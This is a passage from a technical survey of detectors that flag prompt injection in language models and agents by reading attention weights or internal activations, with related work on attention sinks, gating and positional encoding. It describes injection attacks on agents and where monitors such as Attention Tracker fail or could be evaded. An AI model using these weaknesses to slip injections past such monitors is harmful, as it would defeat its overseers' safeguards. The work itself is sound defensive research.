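Most heads don't show the shift clearly, so the method has to choose those that do. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made a second copy of each with a simple injected instruction at the end. They computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of Attn(I) for each head on both sets, and kept the head if

(μ_normal − kσ_normal) − (μ_attack + kσ_attack) > 0

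With the usual setting of k = 4, a head is chosen only if its two averages are far apart compared with the spread within each set. The detector then averages Attn(I) over the chosen heads to get a focus score, and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. This takes one run of the model and no training on real attacks.

Here is an example with three heads. All its numbers are invented.

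| Head | Normal text, mean (SD) | With injection, mean (SD) | Selection score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 (0.05) | 0.20 (0.04) | 0.50 − 0.36 = 0.14 | Yes |
| B | 0.60 (0.08) | 0.35 (0.06) | 0.28 − 0.59 = −0.31 | No |
| C | 0.50 (0.03) | 0.15 (0.04) | 0.38 − 0.31 = 0.07 | Yes |

Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and a new prompt gives 0.30 for head A and 0.22 for head C. The focus score is 0.26, so the detector raises an alarm. If the model instead processes a harmless but very long document and the two heads give 0.44 and 0.30, the score is 0.37 and the detector raises a false alarm. The score can fall because the weight moved to an attack or because it spread over more text, and the detector can't distinguish the two cases.

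Hung and colleagues tested five Transformers with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 on one public set of injections and between 0.97 and 0.99 on another, called deepset. On Llama-3-8B, setting k = 4 kept only three of the 1,024 heads (about 0.3%) and gave an AUROC of 0.986 on deepset, compared with 0.821 when the detector averaged over every head. This is encouraging for hybrids, which have fewer softmax heads but may still contain a few good ones.

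### Whether the heads carry over to agents

Both of those test sets consist of fairly short, single prompts. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, October 2026) tested whether heads chosen on synthetic sentences still work when an agent reads a tool's output. It used the same five model families, all Transformers. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Test set | Llama-3 | Qwen2 | Gemma 2 | Phi-3 | Mistral | Average |
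|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (single prompts) | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| LLMail-Inject (email assistant) | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool use) | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| AgentDojo (multi-step tasks) | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

On AgentDojo, the detector performed close to chance for every family except Gemma. Changing the threshold would not have fixed this. On Llama-3, the focus scores of AgentDojo's clean and attacked examples largely overlapped. Hung and colleagues had found that longer data lowered the focus score only slightly, but AgentDojo's tool outputs are much longer than deepset's prompts.

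Choosing the heads on AgentDojo examples instead of synthetic sentences raised the average only to 0.62, and Gemma's score fell from 0.83 to 0.53. Such a large drop is a reason to be cautious about the differences between model families. Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo examples in total, because longer tasks did not fit in memory.

They got much further by changing how the detector combines the heads. Their version, AttnDA, takes a weighted sum over all heads:

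score = Σ w_h · focus_h

The weight w_h is the difference between the head's average focus on attacks and on clean examples, divided by a measure of how much its focus varies. AttnDA reached an average AUROC of 0.94 on AgentDojo (95% interval 0.84 to 1.00) when it was trained on AgentDojo examples, but only 0.62 when it learned its weights from the synthetic sentences. The learned weights suggest that Attention Tracker failed because its selection rule discards every head that puts a larger share of its attention on the trusted instruction during an attack, the opposite of the expected shift. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of the heads did this on AgentDojo. An operator therefore needs labelled examples from a similar agent to use either method.

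The study also found two problems that would affect anyone moving the detector to a new model. For some models, the original code put the boundaries between instruction and data in the wrong places. It also computed a different quantity from the printed formula:

focus = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

A(I) is the weight on the instruction, and A(D) is the weight on the data. This version ignores all other tokens, which matters because many Transformer heads put much of their weight on the first token regardless of the prompt.

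A more elaborate option is to train a classifier on the full attention maps. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this to address a different weakness in many detectors, which treat any instruction in the data as an attack. Some instructions serve the user's task, such as a grammar tool's advice to an agent to shorten its sentences. AlignSentinel sorts inputs by whether they contain a conflicting instruction, a compatible one or none.

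AlignSentinel collects the attention weight between each input token and each token of the higher-priority instruction, in every head of every layer. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, so each pair of tokens gives a list of 1,152 weights. One version averages these lists over all pairs and classifies the result, while the other passes each list through a small network before averaging. On Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both versions missed at most 5% of the conflicting instructions and raised false alarms on at most 3% of other inputs, averaged over eight subject areas. The second version was usually better.

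Attention Tracker did far worse on the same data. It missed 49–95% of direct injections and 1–49% of indirect ones, depending on the subject area. Jia and colleagues partly blame its fixed threshold. That is plausible for direct injections, because false alarms there never exceeded 2% and a higher threshold might have caught more attacks. GPT-4o wrote both the training and test examples for this benchmark, which probably helped AlignSentinel. On an outside benchmark of direct conflicts, AlignSentinel's averaging version missed 10–16% and its other version missed 4–10%.

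All three models are Transformers. On a hybrid, AlignSentinel's list would contain only the heads in the softmax layers, so an operator would have to train a new classifier for the hybrid.

### Ten attention layers out of forty

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, also published in October, Gupta and Tembey (2026) give the first direct evidence on a hybrid. They ran Attention Tracker and four other detectors on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. According to *Architectural Comparison*, a discussion on the Qwen model's Hugging Face page, the model has the same layout as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Only 10 of its 40 layers produce attention weights. The usual selection rule still found 19 suitable heads in those 10 layers, compared with 12 in Gemma's 30 attention layers.

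Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format, a trusted task followed by external content. The researchers then used another language model to sort the attacks into those the tested model followed and those it did not. Qwen followed 800 and Gemma 569. Each AUROC in the table compares one group of attacks with the harmless prompts.

| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
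|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens probe | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

PIShield is a linear probe on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones. The exposure probe also reads the residual stream just before the answer begins, but was trained on data from agents using tools in AgentDojo. The role probe measures how closely the model's internal representation of the untrusted text resembles that of a system message. The last detector classifies readings from the Jacobian lens. Some of these readings are taken after the answer has begun, so the detector can't always stop a response before it starts.

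On Qwen, Attention Tracker and PIShield both have an overall AUROC of 0.79, but Attention Tracker is much better at detecting attacks that worked, and PIShield is much better at detecting those that failed. Their overall ranking would therefore change with the mix of successful and failed attacks. Successful attacks matter more to an operator, although detecting failed ones can still reveal that someone is attacking the system.

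Gupta and Tembey suggest that probes trained to detect injections respond most to blatant ones, which the model also rejects most easily. Attention Tracker instead measures how much the model draws on the untrusted text when it starts to answer. The exposure probe doesn't fit this explanation well, because it also learned to detect injections from the residual stream, yet it scored higher on successful attacks in both models. It differs from PIShield in its training data and in the layer it reads, and either difference could be responsible. The results therefore don't show that attention weights contain information about attack success that the residual stream lacks.

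How Gupta and Tembey built the attack set also affects the results. To get more successful attacks, they replaced some failed ones with versions that ended with extra text pressing the model to comply. These versions make up 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen and 234 of the 569 on Gemma. The extra text could draw attention simply because it is longer or sits closer to the answer. The researchers caution that wording, length, source and type of attack may explain part of the gap between successful and failed attacks.

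The detector's higher score on Qwen (0.949, versus 0.887 on Gemma 4) doesn't show that it works better on hybrids. The 95% intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the two models come from different companies and differ in size, training data and safety training. They also followed different attacks, and the detector uses a different set of heads in each. Many of Gemma 4's attention layers cover only a sliding window of recent tokens, which can prevent the last token from attending to the trusted task in those layers. With only one model of each kind, any of these differences could explain the gap. A test of architecture would need two models trained on the same data in the same way, one with recurrent layers and one without.

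The experiment shows that ten softmax layers can be enough for detection, but not that they always are, since an injected instruction could also act through the 30 Gated DeltaNet layers. The attention weights are also hard to interpret in both models, because the external content comes after the trusted task. By the middle of the network, the vectors for the external content can already contain information about the task, so a head that attends to them may be retrieving that information rather than the attack.

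The result is also much higher than the near-chance scores on AgentDojo, and differences in setup may explain the gap. Gupta and Tembey used a single prompt with clearly marked sections, which is much closer to the conditions under which Attention Tracker worked before. Kawasaki and Lee also grouped successful and failed attacks together, so if most of the AgentDojo attacks failed on their small models, that would have lowered the detector's scores too. The 0.949 is therefore not a reliable estimate of performance on a hybrid agent.

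### Models and kernels that don't return attention weights

A pure SSM such as Falcon-Mamba has no attention weights for Attention Tracker to use. The hidden attention matrix could substitute for them, but researchers would have to redefine the focus score and choose the units again. None of these studies tested this.

Attention weights are often unavailable in Transformers too, because most deployed models compute attention with fast kernels, which are programs written for a particular kind of processor. The most common one, FlashAttention, avoids storing the full attention matrix. It processes the earlier tokens in blocks and updates a running output, so it holds at most one block of the matrix at a time (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026, *FlashAttention with Statistics*). The full matrix for one layer with 32 heads would take about a gigabyte for 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes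 for 16,000 to 32,000.

A detector that needs attention weights usually has to use eager attention, a slower method that builds the whole attention matrix. Gupta and Tembey used it for Attention Tracker, while most of their other detectors could use the fast kernels. In Kawasaki and Lee's tests at 2,048 tokens, eager attention raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, while a probe on the residual stream needed 2.2 gigabytes. Most of the extra memory for eager attention is unnecessary, since Attention Tracker uses only the last token's row of each matrix.

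The kernel can also compute the required sum as it goes. Let sⱼ be the last token's score for token j before the softmax, and m the largest score so far. The kernel already keeps the sum ℓ, and needs one more number, A:

ℓ = Σ exp(sⱼ − m), over all tokens so far

A = Σ exp(sⱼ − m), over the instruction tokens so far

If a later block contains a larger score, the kernel rescales both sums by the same factor. At the end, A / ℓ is exactly Attn(I). Volodichev and colleagues use this method to measure the share of attention on the whole prompt, and the same calculation works for any fixed set of tokens. Collecting various such statistics from every head of Qwen3-8B made a run 16% slower at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% slower at 35,000. Their code does not support sliding windows, and it processes only complete responses, so it can't yet monitor an answer while the model writes it.

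They developed the kernel for a second family of detectors, which look for hallucinations, meaning claims in an answer that the supplied text does not support. Lookback Lens, for example, compares how much attention a model gives to the supplied text and to its own earlier words. *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) uses three other measurements for each word of the answer: how much attention it receives from later words, how evenly that attention is spread across those words, and how widely the word spreads its own attention over earlier ones. A small trained network then marks the words that are likely unsupported.

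Using attention weights from Llama-3-8B, the best versions of this detector had F1 scores of 55.3% on descriptions of structured data and 44.5% on news summaries. F1 combines the share of flagged words that are unsupported with the share of unsupported words that the detector finds. The same Llama model, fine-tuned to mark unsupported passages directly, scored lower on these two tasks (50.4% and 41.6%) but higher on question answering (59.7% against 56.3%). Lookback Lens scored close to zero on the first two tasks because it had learned to label nearly every word as supported.

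These detectors can check one model's answer by reading the attention of a different model. Ogasa and Arase used Llama to check text from GPT-4 and other models, and a Transformer could check a Mamba model's answers in the same way. This works because whether a text supports an answer doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer. Attention Tracker lacks this advantage because whether an injection succeeds depends on the model reading the prompt. A Transformer's attention weights could show that the Transformer is being diverted, but a Mamba model reading the same prompt might resist the attack, or follow one that the Transformer ignores.

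Volodichev and colleagues also measured how much attention weights add to information available from every architecture. They trained detectors on four sizes of Qwen3, all Transformers, and three sets of answers. With the 8-billion-parameter model on HaluBench, a probe on the residual stream had an F1 of 74.2%, and adding attention features raised it to 79.1%. On TRIVIA+, the same addition made almost no difference (67.0% and 67.1%). Attention features significantly improved F1 in six of the 12 combinations of model and answer set and never significantly reduced it. An evaluator without them would probably lose some accuracy on this task but would still have a working detector.

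### CLASP and a separate Mamba model as the detector

*CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, March 2026) uses a Mamba model to screen documents before any other model reads them. It is meant to catch certain short passages that can make a Mamba model's recurrent state shrink within a few tokens and lose information about the earlier text. The same researchers had previously noticed that Mamba's activations jump in size at such passages, and CLASP looks for that jump.

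CLASP runs each document once through a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 and records the output of 26 of its 64 blocks at every token. The paper calls these vectors block outputs, but from its description of the code, they appear to be the residual stream after each block, not what the block adds to it.

Two sets of features describe each token. The first consists of 45 individual activations. Le Mercier and colleagues chose them by looking for positions in the vector that ranked among the 32 most active at least five percentage points more often on harmful passages than on clean text. Thirteen positions did so in two or more consecutive blocks. The second set has 14 summary statistics for each of the 26 blocks, such as the vector's length, its mean and several percentiles, for a total of 45 + 26 × 14 = 409 features. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, uses these features to estimate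 the probability that the token belongs to a harmful passage. Most of the reported scores use only the 200 most informative features.

The data came from 2,483 résumés, chosen because a company might use a language model to screen job applicants. The researchers made three versions of each résumé: one clean, one with one or two harmful passages from a set of 15, and one with harmless passages of a similar form in the same places. The third version should stop the classifier from relying on position or formatting. CLASP flags a document if at least one of its tokens passes the threshold.

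| Test | F1 by document | F1 by token |
|---|---|---|
| New résumés, familiar passages | 99.3% | 95.9% |
| One passage held out of training | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| A whole group of five held out (average) | 91.6% | 79.2% |

The 91.6% for structurally new passages is the average of 94.3%, 98.3% and 82.2%, the scores when the researchers held out each of the three groups in turn. The lowest-scoring group was also the most varied, so its score may be the best guide to performance on new kinds of attack.

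Even these figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Le Mercier and colleagues chose the 13 activation positions using a separate set of research abstracts, but they appear to have used all 15 passages, including those they later held out. They also set each threshold on the test data.

F1 depends on how common the attacks are, and a third of the test documents contained one. The precision and recall in the paper imply that CLASP raised false alarms on about 0.4% of harmless documents when the passages were familiar, and on about 9% in the weakest test. If one résumé in a hundred contained a harmful passage, 71% of the flagged résumés would contain one at the lower false-alarm rate, but only 8% would in the weakest test. False alarms may be rarer in practice, since half of the harmless test documents contained look-alike passages that ordinary résumés don't have.

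It is also uncertain what CLASP detects. The paper argues that the features capture damage to the recurrent state and will therefore work on other kinds of document, partly because the classifier processes each token separately and so can't memorise whole passages. But Mamba's activations at a token already include information about the tokens before it, so the classifier could be recognising the wording. The harmless passages don't rule this out, because many of them mean the opposite of the harmful ones, and a language model's activations would reflect that difference even if the state remained intact. The paper doesn't report a comparison with a classifier that reads only the text or a test on documents other than résumés, either of which would help to settle the question.

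CLASP also doesn't test whether an attack would have affected the model it protects. The paper presents it as a defence for hybrids, but its experiments measure detection, not whether filtering improves a hybrid's answers. The paper is also inconsistent about the danger to hybrids. One table rates the effect of these passages on hybrids as negligible unless the attacker also adds an injected instruction, while the text says they made the hybrid Jamba's performance collapse on retrieval tasks.

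CLASP uses less than 4 gigabytes of graphics memory and processes 1,032 tokens per second with 32 processor cores, or 129 with one. The researchers did not test it on passages in other languages or against attackers who know about the detector and try to evade it. They recommend pairing CLASP with a general injection detector and having a person review what it flags. Its most common false alarms include semicolons and the word "I", which could disadvantage some applicants because of how they write.

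## Attention variants and positional encodings

A detector that uses attention weights can fail even on a model with softmax attention in every layer. Developers vary how heads share keys, how far back a token can attend and how the model represents word order, and each choice can change what an attention weight means. The best-studied case is the attention sink, the large share of weight that, in many heads, goes to the first token, whatever that token is.

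### Why softmax produces a sink

Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head that looks for opening brackets, for example, must still put its full weight somewhere when the text has none. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) gives this as a widely discussed explanation of attention sinks. The first token is a convenient place for that weight because every later token can attend to it.

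Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, examined how attention sinks work in Llama-3-8B. The first token's keys point in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, which gives it high attention scores. Its value vectors are unusually short, so the weight it receives adds little to the head's output. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a first token whose value vector has length 0.1, and the other 0.1 on a token whose value vector has length 1. The first token then contributes 0.09 and the other token 0.10, although the first token's weight is nine times as large.

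The researchers counted a head as having an attention sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its weight on average. In Llama-3-8B, 99% of heads did. They then trained models with about 60 million parameters that differed only in how they computed attention. With softmax, 18.2% of heads had a sink, compared with 0.4% with a sigmoid function, whose weights don't have to sum to one. Forcing the sigmoid's weights to sum to one raised the figure to 30.2%. The difference between softmax and the unconstrained sigmoid held at one billion parameters, where 45.1% and 2.5% of heads had a sink, respectively.

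Another version kept softmax but gave each head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. The sink moved to that key in 73% of heads and disappeared from the first token. This is good evidence that the sink mainly absorbs surplus attention weight. That role can't explain the state sink in Mamba, which has no sum-to-one constraint.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a stronger result for one artificial task, in which a model must combine information from the context at a trigger token and output zero everywhere else. Any softmax model that solves this task must develop a sink, while a model using ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, can solve it without a sink.

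### How an output gate removes it

A gate gives a head another way to do nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output of attention by numbers between 0 and 1:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(X W)

Y is the attention output, X is the current token's normalised residual stream, W is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. When a head has nothing useful to attend to, the gate can bring its output close to zero.

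The researchers trained several versions of a 15-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens each. The last column gives the largest activation in the residual stream, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate for each head and output entry | 4.8% | 94 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
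| On the values, before attention | 29.7% | 125 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 |

The last row is the most informative, because the sink barely changes when the gate can't close. In the version with the least first-token attention, the gate averaged 0.116, so it suppressed most of the heads' output.

The gate on the values reduced the largest activation by 88%, while attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 29.7%. Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks don't require massive activations. They also write that this gate does not reduce first-token attention, although their own figures show that it does. Sinks and massive activations are therefore only partly separable.

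These results are a problem for any score based on raw attention shares. Suppose a head in an ungated model gives 50% of its attention to the first token, 30% to a trusted instruction and 20% to untrusted text. In a gated model with no sink, the same three-to-two preference would give 60% to the instruction and 40% to the untrusted text. A detector such as Attention Tracker, if set to flag instruction shares below 40%, would flag the first model but not the second. The score in Attention Tracker's original code avoids this problem because it counts only attention to the instruction and the untrusted text, so it is 0.6 in both models.

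That correction doesn't account for the gate itself. A head can give the instruction 60% of its attention weight and still contribute almost nothing to the model's answer if its gate is nearly closed. A researcher can multiply the weights by the gate if it is one number per head, but has to compare the gated vectors instead if the gate has a separate number for each output entry.

Su and colleagues report that Qwen3.5 has output gates in its softmax layers. Gupta and Tembey tested Attention Tracker on a Qwen3.6 model that has the same layout and so probably has the gates too. If it does, the detector's strong results on successful attacks suggest that gates don't necessarily prevent detection when the operator reselects the heads for the new model.

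### Massive activations and sinks in hybrids

In August 2026, Su and colleagues found the spikes before a hybrid's softmax layers by tracking the token that received the most attention in each text and recording its largest activation after every layer. The public checkpoints they tested, which also included Kimi Linear and Zamba2, had 1.2 to 397 billion parameters. The spikes varied in size across models, but their positions followed the placement of the softmax layers.

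The spikes merge into plateaus when softmax layers are closer together. In smaller test models (Gated DeltaNet hybrids with 1.3 billion parameters), activations between two spikes averaged 18% of the lower spike's height when one layer in 12 used softmax, 27% when one in six did, and 78% when one in three did.

Su and colleagues also traced one entry of the residual stream through one of these models. Layer 11 wrote a very large value for one token. In layer 12, a softmax layer, later tokens attended disproportionately to that token. The layer then added a value of the opposite sign, which cancelled most of the spike. Adding output gates to the softmax layers made such spikes much smaller but didn't eliminate them.

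The spikes are important to the model. In six Gated DeltaNet hybrids, setting the first token's four largest entries to zero at the input to every softmax layer reduced average accuracy on ten tasks from 51.6% to 29.4%. Accuracy fell from 36.9% to 4.3% on the hardest of three tests of finding a planted fact in a long text, but only from 70.1% to 66.8% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. In the two models tested with a control, zeroing four random entries had little effect. A researcher who clips outliers or patches the first token in a hybrid could therefore damage retrieval and wrongly attribute the damage to the component under study.

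Yang and Song (*Before Attention Sinks Form*, October 2026) looked for changes in the residual stream before an attention sink appears. They defined the start of a sink as the first layer in which at least half the heads give the first token more than 30% of their attention weight on average. At each layer, they put the vectors for all of a prompt's tokens into a matrix and computed its singular values, which describe how the variation between tokens is spread across directions.

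The test compared prompts only within the same model and layer, so that depth alone couldn't predict whether an attention sink would form in the next layer. Measurements of current attention predicted this with an average precision of 0.857, where 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Adding the singular values raised it to 0.913. The clearest signal for individual prompts came two to three layers before the sink.

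Yang and Song also changed the singular values after a layer had computed its attention. The change they learned for each model weakened sinks in later layers of Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS. Researchers therefore can't assume that edits derived by the same procedure will suppress sinks in every Transformer.

Their definition of a sink also works poorly on a hybrid. In Qwen2.5, with prompts of 256 tokens, every sink that formed started at layer 4. In the hybrid Qwen3.6-27B, only 27 of 50 prompts met the definition. They first did so at layer 15, 47, 55 or 59, and the sink was still present at the next softmax layer in only five cases. The singular values did not reliably improve prediction in this model. The experiment doesn't show whether the recurrent layers are responsible, because output gates could also be the cause if Qwen3.6 kept those of Qwen3.5.

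### Shared keys, compressed caches and sliding windows

Grouped-query attention lets several heads share one set of keys and values. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Llama 3 has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, which makes its cache four times smaller. Each of the 32 heads still has its own attention weights, so a detector that selects heads by their weights can run as before. But editing a cached key or value affects four heads at once. To find out which of the four matters, a researcher has to intervene on the heads' separate outputs.

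Sharing keys could also inflate a count of heads that do a particular job, if all the heads in a group attended to the same token. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) checked this for retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier text. The test hid a random passphrase in a long passage and counted a head as a retrieval head if its strongest attention fell on the passphrase in more than 10% of cases. Groups with at least one retrieval head had an average of 1.5 out of four in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.1 out of seven in Qwen2.5-7B. Fewer than 4% of these groups consisted entirely of retrieval heads, so shared keys don't explain the counts.

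In OLMo-2-7B, which doesn't share keys across heads, disabling the 87 detected heads lowered recall from 100% to zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, which shares them through grouped-query attention, disabling 58 heads lowered recall only to 58%. Disabling the same number of random heads had no effect in either model. Grouped-query attention may not explain the smaller drop, because the models also differ in training data, tokenizer and positional settings, and Bayram says the study can't isolate the cause. The detector may also have missed some of Qwen's heads. A stricter detector, based on attention from the answer back to the passphrase, found a set of heads that overlapped with the first by only 22%.

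Multi-head latent attention, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compresses the cache further. For each token, the model computes one short vector c from the layer's input h, and can rebuild every head's keys and values from it:

c = W_D h, K = W_K c, V = W_V c

The cache stores only c and a small separate key that carries position, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model doesn't even need to rebuild the keys when it generates text. Leaving out the positional part, a head's score can be written in two equivalent ways:

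qᵀ(W_K c) = (W_Kᵀ q)ᵀ c

*TransMLA* (2025) explains that software can use the second form, in which case the full keys never exist in memory. Both forms give the same attention weights, but a tool that reads keys has to reconstruct the keys if the software uses the second form. Editing the latent vector c changes the keys and values of every head in the layer. These points also apply to hybrids such as Kimi Linear, which uses latent attention in its softmax layers.

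*Through the Bottleneck* (2026), which describes itself as the first interpretability study of this design, corrupted tokens and measured the disruption to the compressed vectors. Most of the disruption was within three positions of the corrupted token, and there was almost none beyond about ten. A distant token can still attend to the altered vectors, so the effects on the model's behaviour may not be only local.

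Sliding-window attention gives a weight of exactly zero to any token beyond a fixed distance. In GPT-OSS, which alternates sliding and full attention, the attention sink on the first token therefore seems to disappear in the sliding layers once that token is outside the window, and returns in the full layers. Yang and Song had to measure it in the full layers alone. In the small models that Gu, Pang and colleagues trained, the earliest token still inside the window did not usually become a new sink, and small enough windows prevented sinks altogether.

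A zero attention weight on a trusted instruction can thus mean that the head couldn't reach it, not that an attack drew attention away. Attention Tracker could misread such zeros because it normally selects its heads on short sentences. A sliding-window head might pass that selection but be unable to reach the instruction in a long document. The instruction could still influence the answer indirectly, through intermediate tokens. With a window of 128 tokens, including the current one, information can move forward by up to 127 positions per layer, or 1,270 positions in ten layers.

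### How models represent position

Attention scores depend only on the content of queries and keys unless something adds information about word order. Most current models use rotary encoding, or RoPE, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If R_i is the rotation for position i, the score becomes

(R_i q)ᵀ(R_j k) = qᵀ R_{j−i} k

so it depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on where the pair stands in the text. Different pairs of dimensions rotate at different speeds. With a common setting, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about 0.0001.

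ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases) leaves queries and keys alone and subtracts a penalty for distance:

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j − m |i − j|

The slope m is fixed and differs between heads. With a slope of 0.5, a token at distance 10 has 5 subtracted from its score. Softmax exponentiates scores, so this multiplies the token's unnormalised weight by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. A slope of 0.05 would multiply it by 0.61. Two heads with identical queries and keys can therefore have very different attention maps. The penalty resembles a constant retention factor in a recurrent model (0.61 per token at a slope of 0.5), except that softmax then rescales the weights to sum to one.

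A third option, often called NoPE, uses no explicit encoding. The model can still learn something about order because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Olmicro's softmax layers use NoPE.

Attention heads are hardest to interpret with rotary encoding. Researchers often describe a head without mentioning position, for example by saying that it prefers names to verbs. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) points out that a rotary head could favour one token over another at even positions and reverse that preference at odd ones. With ALiBi, the positional part is a separate term that researchers can analyse by itself.

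Rotary encoding also makes some dimensions of a query or key matter more than others. Bayram zeroed 32 of the 128 dimensions in each of OLMo-2's 30 strongest retrieval heads. Recall fell to 17.5% when these were the slowest-rotating dimensions, but only to 98% when they were chosen at random. Patching part of a query or key can therefore show a large effect or almost none, depending on how fast the patched dimensions rotate.

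### Comparisons with other factors fixed

To isolate the effect of positional encoding, Gu, Pang and colleagues trained the same small model with different encodings and counted the attention heads that had a sink.

| Encoding | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| None | 20.4% | 3.81 |
| ALiBi | 20.8% | 3.71 |
| Fixed position vectors added to the input | 32.7% | 3.74 |
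| Learned position vectors added to the input | 33.1% | 3.79 |

They conclude that positional encoding does not determine whether sinks emerge, and sinks did appear in every version. But the share of affected heads nearly doubled between the first and last rows, so a normal reading for one encoding could look unusual for another. The loss does not reveal this difference. In *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026), ALiBi and rotary models also had almost the same validation loss (2.846 and 2.842).

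In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether ablation picks out the same kind of head under each encoding. They trained six-layer models to report the distance between two trigger words, then removed one head at a time. In the rotary model, removing one first-layer head cut accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other head made little difference. With ALiBi, the effect was spread over many heads.

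The model with no positional encoding showed no critical head either, but its accuracy was only 3.5% before ablation. Ablation can't reveal which heads a model needs for a task it hasn't learned, so this comparison provides little evidence about how such models store position.

The latent-attention model reached 88.3% accuracy, close to the rotary model's 92.6%, but no single head was indispensable. A researcher looking for one head responsible for distance would find it in the rotary model but miss the mechanism in the latent-attention model. The compressed cache may not be the cause of this difference, because latent attention also combines a rotary part with a part that has no positional encoding, and this version had half as many heads.

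In the same study, when a model added position vectors to its input, removing those vectors from the residual stream at any layer hurt accuracy more than removing random vectors of the same size. When the model also used rotary encoding, the difference disappeared after the second layer. Linear probes for position might therefore work at every layer of one model but only in the early layers of another, although the researchers did not train probes.

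No published experiment appears to have trained otherwise identical models with different positional encodings, key sharing or attention windows and then tested a safety detector, such as a harmfulness probe or an injection detector, on each. Attention Tracker's scores on AgentDojo varied widely across the Transformer families in Kawasaki and Lee's tests, but it is unknown how much of that variation comes from the design of their attention.

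## How different architectures solve the same recall task

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) compared seven architectures on a simpler ability, looking up a fact stated earlier in the text. They trained small models of each architecture on the same data, then used activation patching to find out how each one did the task.

### Corrupting a key and restoring it

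The task is associative recall. Each text lists pairs of a key and a value and then repeats one of the keys, and the model has to give the value that came with it:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

The answer is 3. The pairs are random in every text, so a model can't memorise them. In the main experiment, each text had 32 pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values, and each model had two layers.

Transformers usually solve this task by induction, which *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) attributes to two attention heads in different layers. A head in the first layer copies information about each token into the next one, so the vector at 3 also records that C came before it. At the final C, a head in the second layer attends to 3, because its vector records a preceding C, and copies it to the output. The first head's copying depends on token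 order. When Arora and colleagues removed the position embeddings from their largest attention model, its accuracy fell from 100% to 5.6%.

To test for induction, they replaced the key in the relevant pair, for example by changing the first C to B. The final C then matches nothing, and the model can only guess. They ran the model again on this corrupted text, but at the input to the second layer they copied back one token's residual-stream vector from the intact text. The position that brings the answer back shows where the information about the key was when the second layer began:

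- **At the value (3):** the first layer had already attached the key to its value, so the model uses induction.
- **At the query (the final C):** the first layer had already carried the information to the end of the text, so it did the whole lookup by itself.
- **At the key (the first C):** the information had not moved yet, so the second layer did the whole lookup.

Arora and colleagues use "direct retrieval" to mean a lookup within one layer. The table shows the average probability of the right answer, in percent, for the largest models, which use 256 numbers to represent each token.

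| Architecture | Intact text | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

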